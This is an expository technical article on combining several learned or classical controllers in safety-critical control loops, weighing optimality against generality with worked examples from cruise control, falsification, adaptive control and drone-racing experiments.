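# Combining several AI controllers in one safety-critical loop: the trade-off between optimality and generality

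## The control loop, and what optimality and generality mean in it

A controller is a program that turns measurements of a physical system, called the plant, into commands for it. The plant may be a car, a drone or a chemical reactor. Many control engineers now train controllers in simulation instead of writing them by hand, and must choose which situations to train them for. A controller tuned closely to a few situations may fail in others, while one trained for many often performs worse in each. One response is to build an ensemble, which consists of several controllers for the same plant and a rule that turns their proposals into one command. Whether an ensemble is safer than a single broadly trained controller depends on what counts as good and as safe, and a familiar example is enough to make both precise.

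### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver has set, unless that would bring it too close to the car ahead. In *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a worked example from the software company MathWorks, a radar measures the distance to the car ahead and its relative speed. Every tenth of a second, the controller computes a single number, an acceleration between −3 and 2 metres per second squared. The car's acceleration lags behind the command with a time constant of half a second, so it completes only about 63% of a commanded change in the first half second.

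The safe distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the rear car's speed. The rear car starts at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second. Its safe distance is then 38 metres, which leaves a margin of 2 metres. At its set speed of 30 metres per second, it would need 52 metres. The controller's goal is to reach the set speed when the gap is at least the safe distance, and to restore the safe distance when the gap is smaller. The loop fails if the gap ever drops below the safe distance, even if the cars don't touch.

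This is a feedback loop. The command changes the car's speed, the speed changes the gap, the radar measures the new gap, and the next command depends on that measurement. Feedback allows a controller to correct for disturbances that its designers never listed, such as a slope or a gust of wind. It also spreads mistakes, because a poor command now alters the measurements on which all later commands rest. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, collected nine simulated systems with this structure, among them a steam condenser, a wind turbine and a rocket landing. ("Cyber-physical" is the research literature's word for a machine under the control of a program.)

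Two common types of traditional controller are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) and model predictive control (MPC). A PID controller adds three terms, based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. At each step, MPC uses a model of the plant to predict the near future and computes the command that gives the best result over that period.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the hand-made rule with a neural network trained by trial and error. The network issues commands in a simulated plant and receives a number called the reward at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The controller needs no explicit model of the plant, but the resulting system is harder to inspect. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compared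 the hand-made and learned versions of eight systems and found that the learned ones had on average 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections.

Much depends on the reward. MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* trains a network for the same car over 500 simulated drives of up to a minute each (DDPG is the learning algorithm). The network receives the speed error e, which is the difference between a reference speed and the actual one, together with the integral of e and the car's own speed. The reward at each step is

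r = −(0.1 e² + u²) + M

where u is the previous acceleration command, and M is 1 if the speed error is at most half a metre per second and 0 otherwise. The gap appears nowhere in the formula. It acts only through the reference speed: the driver's set speed while the gap exceeds the safe distance, and otherwise the lower of the set speed and the speed of the car ahead. Two cars holding the same steady speed five metres apart would therefore earn the full reward of 1 at every step. In the demonstration run the gap does fall below the safe distance after 30 seconds. The trained car then matches the speed of the car ahead, and no term in the reward favours opening the distance again. A high reward and a safe drive are different things, and a separate statement of the requirement is needed to tell them apart.

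### Specifications and the search for violations

A specification states what the system must always or eventually do, in a form that a computer can check on a recorded run. For cruise control, Song and colleagues require that the distance to the car ahead never drop below the safe distance during a 50-second run. They write this in signal temporal logic, a language that combines inequalities between measured signals with logical words such as "and" and "not" and time operators such as "always" and "eventually".

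A specification in this language gives more than a pass or a fail. It assigns each run a robustness score ρ, which for the safe-distance requirement is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 50 s of [ gap(t) − safe distance(t) ]

A score of +3 means the car had at least 3 metres to spare throughout, and a score of −3 means it was 3 metres too close at the worst moment. The car in the first MathWorks example starts with a margin of 2 metres, so no run from that position can score above +2. The score for "always" is the lowest in the window, the score for "eventually" is the highest, and the score for "and" is the lower of the two scores it combines.

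*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with a speed limit of 120 that applies for the first 20 seconds. A car that peaks just under 119.6 in that time scores +0.42, and one that reaches 120.2 scores −0.21. The first car also exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are over, but it passes because the specification doesn't cover that period.

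Falsification uses the score ρ to search for an input that makes the controller violate its requirement. A program simulates one input, computes ρ, uses the scores so far to propose an input that should score lower, and repeats this until ρ turns negative or it reaches the simulation limit. For cruise control, the input is the acceleration of the car ahead over time. Song and colleagues first gave each of their cruise controllers 100 random inputs, and none led to a violation of the safe distance. They then ran four search algorithms, with 30 trials each and up to 300 simulations per trial. The most successful algorithm made the MPC controller violate the safe distance in 16 of the 30 trials, after about 100 simulations on average. For the three learned controllers, the best search against each succeeded in 25, 9 and 1 of the 30 trials. All three had learned from a reward that penalised short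 distances, so the penalty alone does not ensure safety.

A hundred random runs without a failure are thus weak evidence, because a controller that fails in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent ones. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists, especially if the tool is an older one. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose the inputs, giving it access to signal names such as "throttle" and "brake". On 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, this method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools to find a violation.

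Falsification does not, however, measure how often a system fails. Its methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave other possible ones unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). The 16 broken trials out of 30 show how easily a search finds a bad case, not that the car would come too close on half of its drives. The failure probability measures how often that would happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the chance of a violation when disturbances occur as often as a model of the real environment predicts.

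### Cost, violation, gap and coverage

Let π stand for a controller, which the learning literature calls a policy, and ξ for a context. A context is the set of conditions that change how the plant behaves or what it must do, such as load, weather, road type or a worn part. The system's operational domain is the set of all contexts in which it has to work. Two quantities describe a controller in a context.

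- J(π,ξ) is its cost there, for instance how far the car stays below the set speed on average.
- V(π,ξ) is the probability that a run there violates the specification. It is a probability because the car ahead brakes differently from run to run, even on the same road in the same weather.

Optimality concerns the first quantity. The optimality gap of π in ξ is

J(π,ξ) − min over all controllers π′ of J(π′,ξ)

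and it is zero when no controller does better in that context. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, use the same term for a difference in rewards, averaged over contexts. An average can hide a context in which the controller does badly, which is a reason to keep the gap separate for each. In most plants nobody knows the lowest possible cost. Benjamins and colleagues approximate the optimum by training a separate controller for each context. Such a controller may itself fall short of the best, and the measured gap then comes out too small.

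Generality concerns the second quantity. The coverage of π is the share of the operational domain in which V(π,ξ) ≤ δ, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. How strict the limit δ is depends on the length of a run. An hour of driving contains 72 runs of 50 seconds, so a δ of 1% would permit about 0.7 violations an hour.

One controller can do better than another on one of the two measures and worse on the other. As an invented example, suppose four contexts are equally common, δ is 1%, and cost is the average shortfall from the set speed in metres per second.

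| Context | Lowest possible cost | Fast controller: J | Fast controller: V | Cautious controller: J | Cautious controller: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, empty car | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| Dry road, loaded car | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8% | 4.0 | 0.05% |
| Wet road, empty car | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3% | 4.1 | 0.2% |
| Wet road, loaded car | 1.3 | 1.5 | 12% | 4.2 | 0.7% |

The fast controller has an average gap of 0.1 and a coverage of 50%, while the cautious one has an average gap of 2.95 and a coverage of 100%. Training can deliberately produce cautious controllers. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) describes how controllers that learn against the worst possible conditions avoid the worst outcomes but act "highly conservatively" in ordinary ones. In the extreme case, a controller could keep a car at a safe distance from the traffic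 ahead by leaving it parked, so Song and colleagues also require the car to move.

Neither measure is the same as safety. The optimality gap does not depend on V, and the controller with the lowest cost may well tailgate. A safe controller can therefore have a gap that cannot be closed without violating the specification. Coverage is closer to a measure of safety, but it treats a context with a 1.1% chance of violation the same as one with 12%, ignores how bad each violation is, and misses anything the specification omits. A controller with 99% coverage can still be dangerous if the remaining 1% is driving on black ice.

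### One controller or several

A generalist is a controller trained for the whole operational domain, often by domain randomization, which means training in simulations whose physical parameters vary at random. A specialist is a controller trained for a narrow part of that domain. The question is whether to spend a fixed budget of simulation, computing and engineering time on one generalist or on several specialists and a rule for combining them.

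Specialist controllers can perform worse outside the context where they trained. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "generalization gap" for the difference between a controller's performance in its training context and its performance in another. This differs from the optimality gap, which compares different controllers in the same context. In the paper's example of a cart that balances a pole, a controller's performance falls as the new context differs more from the training context.

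With the same invented figures, an ensemble whose rule puts the fast controller in charge on dry roads and the cautious one on wet roads has 100% coverage and an average gap of about 1.5, half that of the cautious controller alone. The safety case must cover the rule as well as the controllers. If the rule mistakes a wet road for a dry one on one drive in ten, the chance of violation with a loaded car on a wet road rises from 0.7% to about 1.8%, which is over the limit, and coverage drops to 75%.

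Such rules either blend controllers' outputs or select one controller. Blending computes the command from several outputs, so if one controller outputs braking at 1 metre per second squared and another outputs 3, the car may brake at 2. Selection gives one controller sole command at each moment. A component called the supervisor selects that controller, and when no other controller qualifies, it may switch to a fail-safe controller, which is simple, verified and usually slower.

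## Why one controller may not do well in every situation

A supervisor or blending rule adds another part that can fail, so an ensemble is only worth building if a single controller falls short. A single controller can fall short when different contexts need different commands, when the requirements conflict, when it cannot tell which context it is in, or when training on one task undoes what it learned on another. Longer training helps with only some of these problems.

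### Plants that respond differently to the same command

Take a plant with one measured number, the error x, which the controller should bring to zero. At each step the controller issues a command u, and the next error is

x′ = x + b·u

The number b describes how strongly the plant responds. An empty car, for example, slows down more than a loaded one under the same braking force. Suppose the controller follows the rule u = −k·x, where the gain k is constant. Then x′ = (1 − b·k)·x, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − b·k. A factor of 0 removes the error in one step, a factor between −1 and 1 shrinks it, and a factor outside that range makes it grow. A negative factor means the plant overshoots zero.

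Let b be 1 in one context and 3 in the other. The table gives the factor for three gains.

| Gain | Factor at b = 1 | Factor at b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, the specialist for b = 1 | 0 | −2 |
| k = 1/3, the specialist for b = 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| k = 1/2, the best shared gain | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Each specialist removes the error in one step in its own context. In the wrong context, the gain of 1/3 reduces the error slowly, while the gain of 1 doubles it at every step. The shared gain of 1/2 halves the error at every step in both contexts, so it takes seven steps to bring the error below 1% of its starting value. A lower gain would leave more of the error at b = 1, and a higher one would overshoot further at b = 3.

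The compromise gets worse as the contexts differ more. If b can take any value between two positive limits, and r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, the best shared gain is 2 divided by the sum of the two limits. Its worst-case factor is (r − 1)/(r + 1). For r = 9 this is 0.8, and the error takes 21 steps to fall below 1% of its initial value. For r = 99 it is 0.98, and the same reduction takes 228 steps. The factor is always below 1, so the shared controller always removes the error eventually. If the specification requires only that, the controller has full coverage but a large optimality gap.

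A change of sign is more serious. If b is either 1 or −1, as with a motor that someone may have wired backwards, the factors are 1 − k and 1 + k. No constant gain works in both contexts, because a positive k makes the error grow in one, a negative k makes it grow in the other, and k = 0 leaves it unchanged in both.

More training solves neither problem. When b is 1 or 3, training can only bring the gain closer to 1/2, and when b is 1 or −1, no good gain exists.

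### One linear controller for several plants

Control theorists use the term simultaneous stabilisation for the general question of whether one controller can stabilise several plants, so that errors die out instead of growing. A traditional example, noted by a reviewer of Blondel's *Simultaneous stabilization of linear systems* (1994), is an aircraft that takes off, flies and lands. Another is a plant that must remain stable after one of its parts has failed.

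Engineers can calculate from the coefficients of two linear plants whether one controller can stabilize both. For three plants, Blondel and Gevers (1993), in *Simultaneous Stabilizability of 3 Linear-systems Is Rationally Undecidable*, proved that no finite combination of the four basic arithmetic operations, "and", "or" and comparisons such as "greater than", applied to the coefficients, gives the right answer in every case. Bertilsson and Blondel (1996), in *Transcendence in Simultaneous Stabilization*, extended the result to procedures that can also compute the roots of polynomials.

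Three plants can share a controller, as those with b = 1, 2 and 3 share the gain 1/2. The theorem rules out only a general test for whether a shared linear time-invariant controller exists. Such a controller computes each command as a weighted sum of present and past measurements and past commands, with fixed weights. The theorem also sets no limit on the controller's order, which is roughly the number of past values it uses. Once engineers fix a maximum order, a test exists, though the computation may be very long. Bertilsson and Blondel therefore regard the result as less significant in practice. The theorem concerns only stability, and it does not apply to neural networks, whose commands are not weighted sums of their measurements.

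One example illustrates how using past values can help a single controller stabilise three plants: x′ = u, x′ = δ·x + u and x′ = −δ·x + u, where δ is a positive number. A rule that uses only the present error can stabilise all three only if δ is below 1, when they are already stable without a controller. A linear controller of unlimited order can stabilise them if δ is below about 4.377. Beyond that, no linear time-invariant controller can.

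An engineer can search for a shared controller by trying controllers of order one, two, three and so on, and will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and no procedure of the kind the theorem covers can detect this in every case. A failed search for one controller is therefore weak evidence that several are necessary, and so is a failed training run.

### Requirements that conflict in one reward

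Reinforcement learning normally works with a single reward, so designers with several requirements usually give each one a weight and add them up. Sometimes no choice of weights produces the behaviour they want. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a patrol task. A drone must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and otherwise as much time as possible at its base. From the base it must fly to one of the sites, and at a site it can either stay or return to the base. If it tosses a coin at every step to choose between its two options, it spends a third of its time at the base and a third at each site, which is the best possible result.

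Now let the reward be 1 for each step at the base and λ for each step at a site.

- If λ is below 1, the drone earns most by returning to the base after every visit. The two sites together then get half of its time, though they need two thirds.
- If λ is above 1, it earns most by flying to one site and staying there.
- If λ is exactly 1, every behaviour earns the same, and the reward gives no reason to prefer the right one.

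Unequal weights for the two sites only make the drone abandon the site with the lower weight. Longer training doesn't help, because the drone can earn the highest possible reward without patrolling correctly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose letting the weights change while the drone is flying. A site's weight rises when the drone has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough, and the controller receives the current weights as an extra input. They proved that the drone then meets its requirements on average in the long run and comes close to the best possible result on the remaining goal. The proof assumes, among other things, that some behaviour meets all the requirements with room to spare. In effect, the changing weights switch the drone between behaviours, much as a supervisor switches between controllers. However, a long-run average is a weak guarantee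 for a safety requirement, because a car that keeps its distance 99% of the time may well meet the requirement on average but still violate a specification that it must always keep its distance.

Similar problems occur in more realistic plants. SIEGE is a framework for building ensembles of learned controllers. Its developers tried a reward that weighted all specifications equally and carried a very large penalty for any violation, but no single controller handled all the specifications well. This was one reason they turned to ensembles. In the benchmark by Song and colleagues, two learned controllers for automatic parking violated the safety requirement in the first simulation of every falsification trial, while none of the four search algorithms made the MPC controller violate it. The researchers suspect that a single learned controller copes badly with many requirements or with several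 outputs at once.

These failures are less conclusive than the patrol example because a different reward, network or learning algorithm might have produced a good parking controller. In the patrol example, a reader can check every possible weighting.

### Contexts that the measurements do not reveal

In the example where b is 1 or 3, a controller that could measure b would use u = −x/b and remove the error in one step in either context. The compromise is necessary because the controller receives only x. A controller without memory has to respond the same way to identical measurements, even when they come from contexts that require different commands.

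Domain randomization can produce cautious controllers, partly because a controller may not know which system it is controlling. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes a controller trained on many simulated quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. Some have weak motors and will crash from certain positions unless the controller abandons its manoeuvre to save them. A memoryless controller cannot tell which drone it is flying, so it has to make the rescue move whenever it is in one of those positions, even on a drone agile enough to carry on.

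Contexts can also be hidden even when the sensors miss nothing. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so training favours the map. If it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would work better. The map always shows where the otters are, but after limited training the robot can't be sure of reading it correctly.

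Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the controller cannot observe everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the cause is a lack of knowledge. Each run starts with a random draw from all the environments consistent with the training data, weighted by how probable each is given that data. The controller cannot observe which environment it is in. If the probabilities are right, its expected reward in this problem equals its expected reward in use.

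The consequences can be seen in a guessing game where the controller has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose that after training there is an 80% chance that the picture shows a shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat (invented figures).

- With memory, the controller answers "shirt" and then, if necessary, "coat". It makes 0.2 mistakes on average.
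- Without memory and with a fixed answer, it repeats "shirt" forever, and one time in five it never finishes.
- Without memory, the best approach is to answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. That means "shirt" two thirds of the time, and 0.8 mistakes on average.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained a controller for a game of this kind with a standard algorithm, it repeated its wrong answers. They also proved that a controller that is optimal in one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily badly in new contexts, compared with the best controller for the epistemic POMDP. The best controller generally needs memory. The best controller without memory may have to choose actions at random, and few engineers would accept that in a car's brakes.

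Using several controllers can help with this kind of uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained four networks for each of four video games on overlapping samples of 200 game levels, penalised the networks for disagreeing, and merged their outputs. On new levels, the merged controller scored higher than a single network in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. In a comparison on a maze game, four networks trained without the penalty also beat the single one, but by less. None of the networks specialised in a particular kind of level, so the gain came from hedging against limited data. Video games also differ greatly from physical plants, so the results may not carry over.

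More training solves part of the problem if it adds new contexts and not just more time in the old ones. With enough zoos, the robot would learn to read maps reliably. But a controller that receives only the present x cannot determine the value of b, however much training data it has.

### Tasks that interfere in one network

A neural network stores what it learns in one set of weights, so training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training on many tasks as a balance between the benefits of shared knowledge and the risk of "negative interference".

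The controller with a single gain k is an extreme case. Training at b = 3 brings k to 1/3, and later training at b = 1 moves it to 1. The controller now doubles the error at b = 3, where it used to be perfect. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it also happens in neural networks. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a drone-racing controller on four tracks in turn, with 125 million simulation steps on each. The controller learned every track, but each time training moved to the next track, its success on the earlier ones fell to zero and did not recover.

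More training on the newest track would not restore performance on the earlier ones. Training on all the contexts in parallel avoids this loss, and Green and colleagues trained their general racing controller in 96 simulated environments at once. However, the controller must still compromise between contexts. A single gain trained on b = 1 and b = 3 together to minimize the average squared error after one step settles at 0.4. Each step then shrinks the error to 60% of its previous size when b = 1 and to 20% when b = 3.

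The size of the network matters too. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) examines loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new experience. This loss appeared to depend on the network's size relative to the variety of its tasks. Parts of the large networks stayed idle on a set of 10 tasks, but on a set of 50 the units remained active even as the networks grew. A larger network thus seems to need more varied tasks to make use of its size.

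Interference is a fault of the training process and does not show that a good single controller is impossible. Engineers can reduce it by changing the order or variety of the training tasks, or the size of the network. Specialist controllers avoid it if they share no weights.

### A controller that remembers and adapts

A single controller with memory can identify which context it is in and change its response, which is a serious objection to using any of this as an argument for ensembles. For example, no constant gain works for the plant with b = 1 or b = −1, but a controller with memory can start with the trial command u = −x. If b is 1, this removes the error. If b is −1, the error doubles to 2x, which shows the sign of b, and the controller then removes the error with u = 2x. The same trial works when b is 1 or 3, and the controller needs at most two steps, while the best constant gain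 needs seven to get the error below 1%.

However, the trial command may briefly double the error from its starting value. If the specification allows no more than 1.5 times that value, the trial itself can cause a violation. Some risk is unavoidable because, while the sign is unknown, any nonzero command increases the error in one of the two contexts. A smaller trial command, such as u = −0.1·x, is safer. It raises the error by at most 10% and reveals the sign just as well, provided nothing else disturbs the plant. If gusts or sensor noise can shift the measured error by up to w at each step, only a trial command larger than w is certain to reveal the sign.

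Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, developed a general version of this idea for plants that are known to belong to a finite list. In Rantzer's example, the controller has to hold an object in position by pushing it, without knowing whether a push will move it forwards or backwards. No linear controller can stabilise this plant, however many past values it uses, but the adaptive one can. It stores a model and a gain for each plant on the list. At every step it compares each model's predictions with all the measurements so far, and it applies the gain that belongs to the model with the smallest sum of squared errors:

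u = −K_i·x, where i is the model with the smallest Σ (predicted − measured)²

Each gain acts as a specialist controller, and the comparison of models acts as the supervisor that selects among them. From the outside, this is one controller with memory, but it is designed as an ensemble with selection.

Remembering old data can also make a controller slower to adapt. In one simulation, Rantzer reversed the sign of the plant's response after ten steps. The controller took longer to adapt than it had at the start, because the earlier data still supported the old model. A part that breaks in mid-flight would cause this kind of change. A controller that discarded old data sooner would detect the change earlier, but it would also be more likely to respond to noise as if it were a change.

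In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) calculated how much a learned controller loses by having to discover its context. They compared the best controller with memory that domain randomization can produce to one that is optimal for the actual plant. If there are finitely many possible plants and any two differ clearly in at least one situation, the total loss over H steps grows no faster than (log H)³. Without that clear difference, it grows roughly with the square root of H. In both cases, the average loss per step approaches zero in long runs.

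These results assume that the simulations include the real plant and that training finds the best possible controller. They also require that the controller can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the fastest rate possible. The guarantee therefore fails if a trial command can cause a crash, because a wrecked car cannot return to the road.

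Experiments suggest that the approach works on real machines. In 2017, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* reported that controllers with memory coped with more variation in training than memoryless ones and carried over better to a real robot. Eschmann and colleagues later trained 1,000 specialists, one for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, and then trained a single network with memory to imitate them all. The network has only 2,084 adjustable numbers, but it flew ten real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms and adapted to each within milliseconds. It infers whatever it needs from how the drone responds to its commands, without having been trained to estimate the drone's mass or thrust.

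Adding memory to a controller does not always help. When Green and colleagues added it to their racing controller, its combined score for success and speed on new tracks fell by 13.4%. They suspect that the measurements, which included the positions of the next two gates, already contained nearly everything the controller needed. When the measurements include everything important, memory mostly makes training and computation more demanding.

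The limits in the earlier examples therefore apply only to fixed controllers, meaning those that cannot change how they respond when the context changes. A large enough network that measures or infers its context may do internally what an ensemble does with separate controllers, and for quadrotors a very small network was enough. In Rantzer's controller, however, engineers can see at every step which model best fits the data so far and which gain is in use, and they can test each gain separately. In the quadrotor network, the same information is spread over the activity of a hidden layer, and there is no separate supervisor to test.

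## What generality costs a single learned controller in experiments

Theory does not settle how much performance a controller must lose to handle more contexts. A controller that uses one constant gain for very different plants is very slow, but one that can identify its context may lose almost nothing. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured this loss by training one controller for many contexts (a generalist) and comparing it with controllers trained for one context each (specialists). In a specialist's own context, a generalist may be slower, crash more often, or both.

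### Domain randomization

In domain randomization, the simulator draws new parameters at the start of each run from ranges an engineer has chosen. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the usual parameters: mass and its distribution, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor errors, late measurements and outside disturbances. Some projects use much wider ranges than others. An engineer who has measured a drone may vary each parameter within 10% of its measured value. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on simulated drones weighing between 20 grams and 2 kilograms.

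Training then looks for the controller π with the highest average reward:

maximise over π: the average of R(π,ξ) over contexts ξ drawn from p

Here R(π,ξ) is the expected total reward in context ξ, and p is the distribution from which the simulator draws contexts. The goal is an average because each network update uses a batch of runs, and a context influences the update in proportion to how often the simulator draws it.

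When a controller is trained to maximise its average score, gains in one context can make up for losses in another. Suppose that 5% of simulated cars have worn brakes (an invented figure), and that a change to the controller raises the score by 1 point with good brakes but lowers it by 10 with worn ones. The average rises by 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so training favours the change. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range containing the real plant's value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value, and recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average.

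Engineers can counteract this by changing p during training. Konstantaropoulos and colleagues had the simulator sample the drones with the lowest recent rewards more often. Automatic domain randomization widens each range once the controller performs well enough within the current one.

A wider randomization range covers larger simulator errors. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it also makes the task harder to learn and may lead to more conservative controllers. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* therefore advises engineers to measure the plant as accurately as is practical when a task demands precision, and to randomize only around the remaining uncertainty.

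### One network for two racing drones

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured both drawbacks on two racing drones, called 3-inch and 5-inch after their propeller size. The 3-inch drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the 5-inch drone, and its motors spin about 50% faster. The track was a figure of eight with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. Every controller was a small network that computed four motor commands from the drone's current state and the positions of the next two gates.

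The generalist trained on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones. The thrust coefficient, for example, varied between 10 and 30, and its measured values are 14.3 for the 3-inch drone and 27.1 for the 5-inch one. Ferede and colleagues also trained four specialists for each drone. One used the drone's measured parameters without variation, and the other three trained with each parameter varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. All nine networks trained for 100 million simulation steps.

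The researchers then simulated 1,000 runs of up to 12 seconds with every network on both drones. They also flew each specialist three times on its own real drone and the generalist three times on each drone. The table gives each specialist's results only on its own drone.

| Network | Simulated crashes, 3-inch | Real gates passed, 3-inch | Real mean speed, 3-inch | Simulated crashes, 5-inch | Real gates passed, 5-inch | Real mean speed, 5-inch |
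|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 5.4% | 31 | 6.4 m/s | 1.2% | 46 | 7.8 m/s |
| Specialist, 30% | 0.0% | 37 | 6.4 m/s | 0.1% | 41–42 | 7.0 m/s |
| Specialist, 20% | 0.0% | 35–36 | 6.5 m/s | 0.3% | 48–49 | 8.1 m/s |
| Specialist, 10% | 0.3% | 38–39 | 7.1 m/s | 1.5% | 46–47 | 8.7 m/s |
| Specialist, 0% | 0.6% | 5–7 | 6.5 m/s | 2.0% | 8–13 | 7.3 m/s |

On the 3-inch drone, the generalist crashed far more often in simulation than any of the specialists, but on the 5-inch drone it crashed less often than the two specialists with the least randomization. Specialists flying the other drone crashed in 99.8% to 100% of runs. Even 30% randomization did not help, because the ranges around the two drones still did not overlap. The thrust coefficient was at most 18.6 in the range around the 3-inch drone and at least 19.0 in the range around the 5-inch one.

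The specialists trained without randomization earned the highest rewards in simulation, but in real flight they failed after 5 to 13 gates, or within about four seconds at the other networks' pace. They had fitted the simulated drone too closely to handle the real one. Even a specialist therefore needed some generality to fly its own drone safely.

The generalist passed a fifth fewer gates than the best specialist on the 3-inch drone and about 5% fewer on the 5-inch drone. Mean speed alone can hide this difference. On the 3-inch drone, the generalist was as fast on average as the specialist with 30% randomization but passed six fewer gates, because it flew about 2.5 metres per gate instead of 2.1.

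On the 5-inch drone, the generalist was faster and passed more gates than the specialist trained with 30% randomization. This may be because the specialist trained on more lopsided drones, even though its range covered only one size of drone. In its training, each motor's effect on roll could vary independently by more than 200 units, whereas in the generalist's training the four motors' effects stayed within 50 units of a shared value.

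The reward also encouraged some risk. It gave the drone about one point for each metre of progress towards the next gate and took away 10 points for a collision, which also ended the run. A network that scores 78 points in a full run loses about 49 if it crashes halfway. One more crash in every hundred runs therefore lowers the average score by about half a point, and flying 1% faster raises it by more than that. In simulation, the specialists with less randomization scored higher and crashed slightly more often.

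Three real flights per network are too few to compare crash rates, because a drone that crashes in 5.4% of flights has an 85% chance of completing three in a row.

### Speed and reliability in a race

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomous drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and also beat three human world champions. It had to fly two laps through 11 gates using only one camera and its own motion sensors. The team trained six networks and named each after its best time in whole seconds. M16, the fastest, took 16.56 seconds. M23, the most reliable, took at least 23 seconds, nearly 40% longer.

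M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), while the faster M17 completed five of its seven (71.4%). The difference could be chance, since a network as reliable as M23 would fail at least twice in seven flights about 19% of the time. M17 crashed twice because hard manoeuvres and vibration overloaded the accelerometer, and its false readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its position. The team then changed the software to replace such readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and M17 completed all three flights with this change.

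The networks differed in more than domain randomization. M16 trained with parameters varied by 15% to 50%, and M23 with parameters varied by 40% to 55%. M23's reward also stopped counting progress beyond 10 metres per second, and its simulated gates were narrower, which forced it to fly closer to their centres. The comparison shows that the team could trade speed for reliability, but it does not show how much of that trade came from randomization.

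On the fastest lap, the real drone's measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the model's nominal values by more than 30%, but M16 still finished. Such differences may be why networks trained without any randomization fail on real drones.

In simulation, with every parameter varied by 30%, all six networks completed about 90% of runs. The simulator predicted their real completion times well but crashes less accurately, because it did not reproduce the errors in the camera-based position estimate. Crash rates measured only in simulation therefore warrant more caution than lap times.

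### Generalists that gave up less

Several results from 2026 show a smaller loss of performance from generality. Green and colleagues tested their general racing controller on 40 tracks it had not been trained on, with 25 simulated runs on each. Human designers made nine of the tracks, and a program generated the other 31. The controller completed at least one lap without crashing in 69.8% of runs. Controllers trained on a single track did so in none, and an earlier method for general racing did so in 2.4%.

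On four of the human-designed tracks, Green and colleagues compared the generalist's lap times with those of specialist controllers, each trained for one track. They report that the generalist was 14.52% slower, with the difference expressed as a share of the generalist's own lap time. As a share of the specialists' lap times, the generalist's laps were between 9% and 37% longer, and 18% longer on average.

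The effect of generality on crashes is harder to judge. The generalist failed on new tracks in three runs out of ten, but most of these tracks had no specialist for comparison, so the failures show the limits of its coverage rather than what it lost by being general. On the four real tracks, it completed every run.

The specialists' 0% seems to come from memorising one path. One controller crashed after passing through a gate that the researchers had added on its usual path. Another turned right on a new track because the first turn on its training track had been to the right. Specialists trained on a small family of tracks might cope better with new ones. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) trained a racing controller on four varied tracks and found only a "marginal performance gap" to track-specific controllers on tracks it had not seen.

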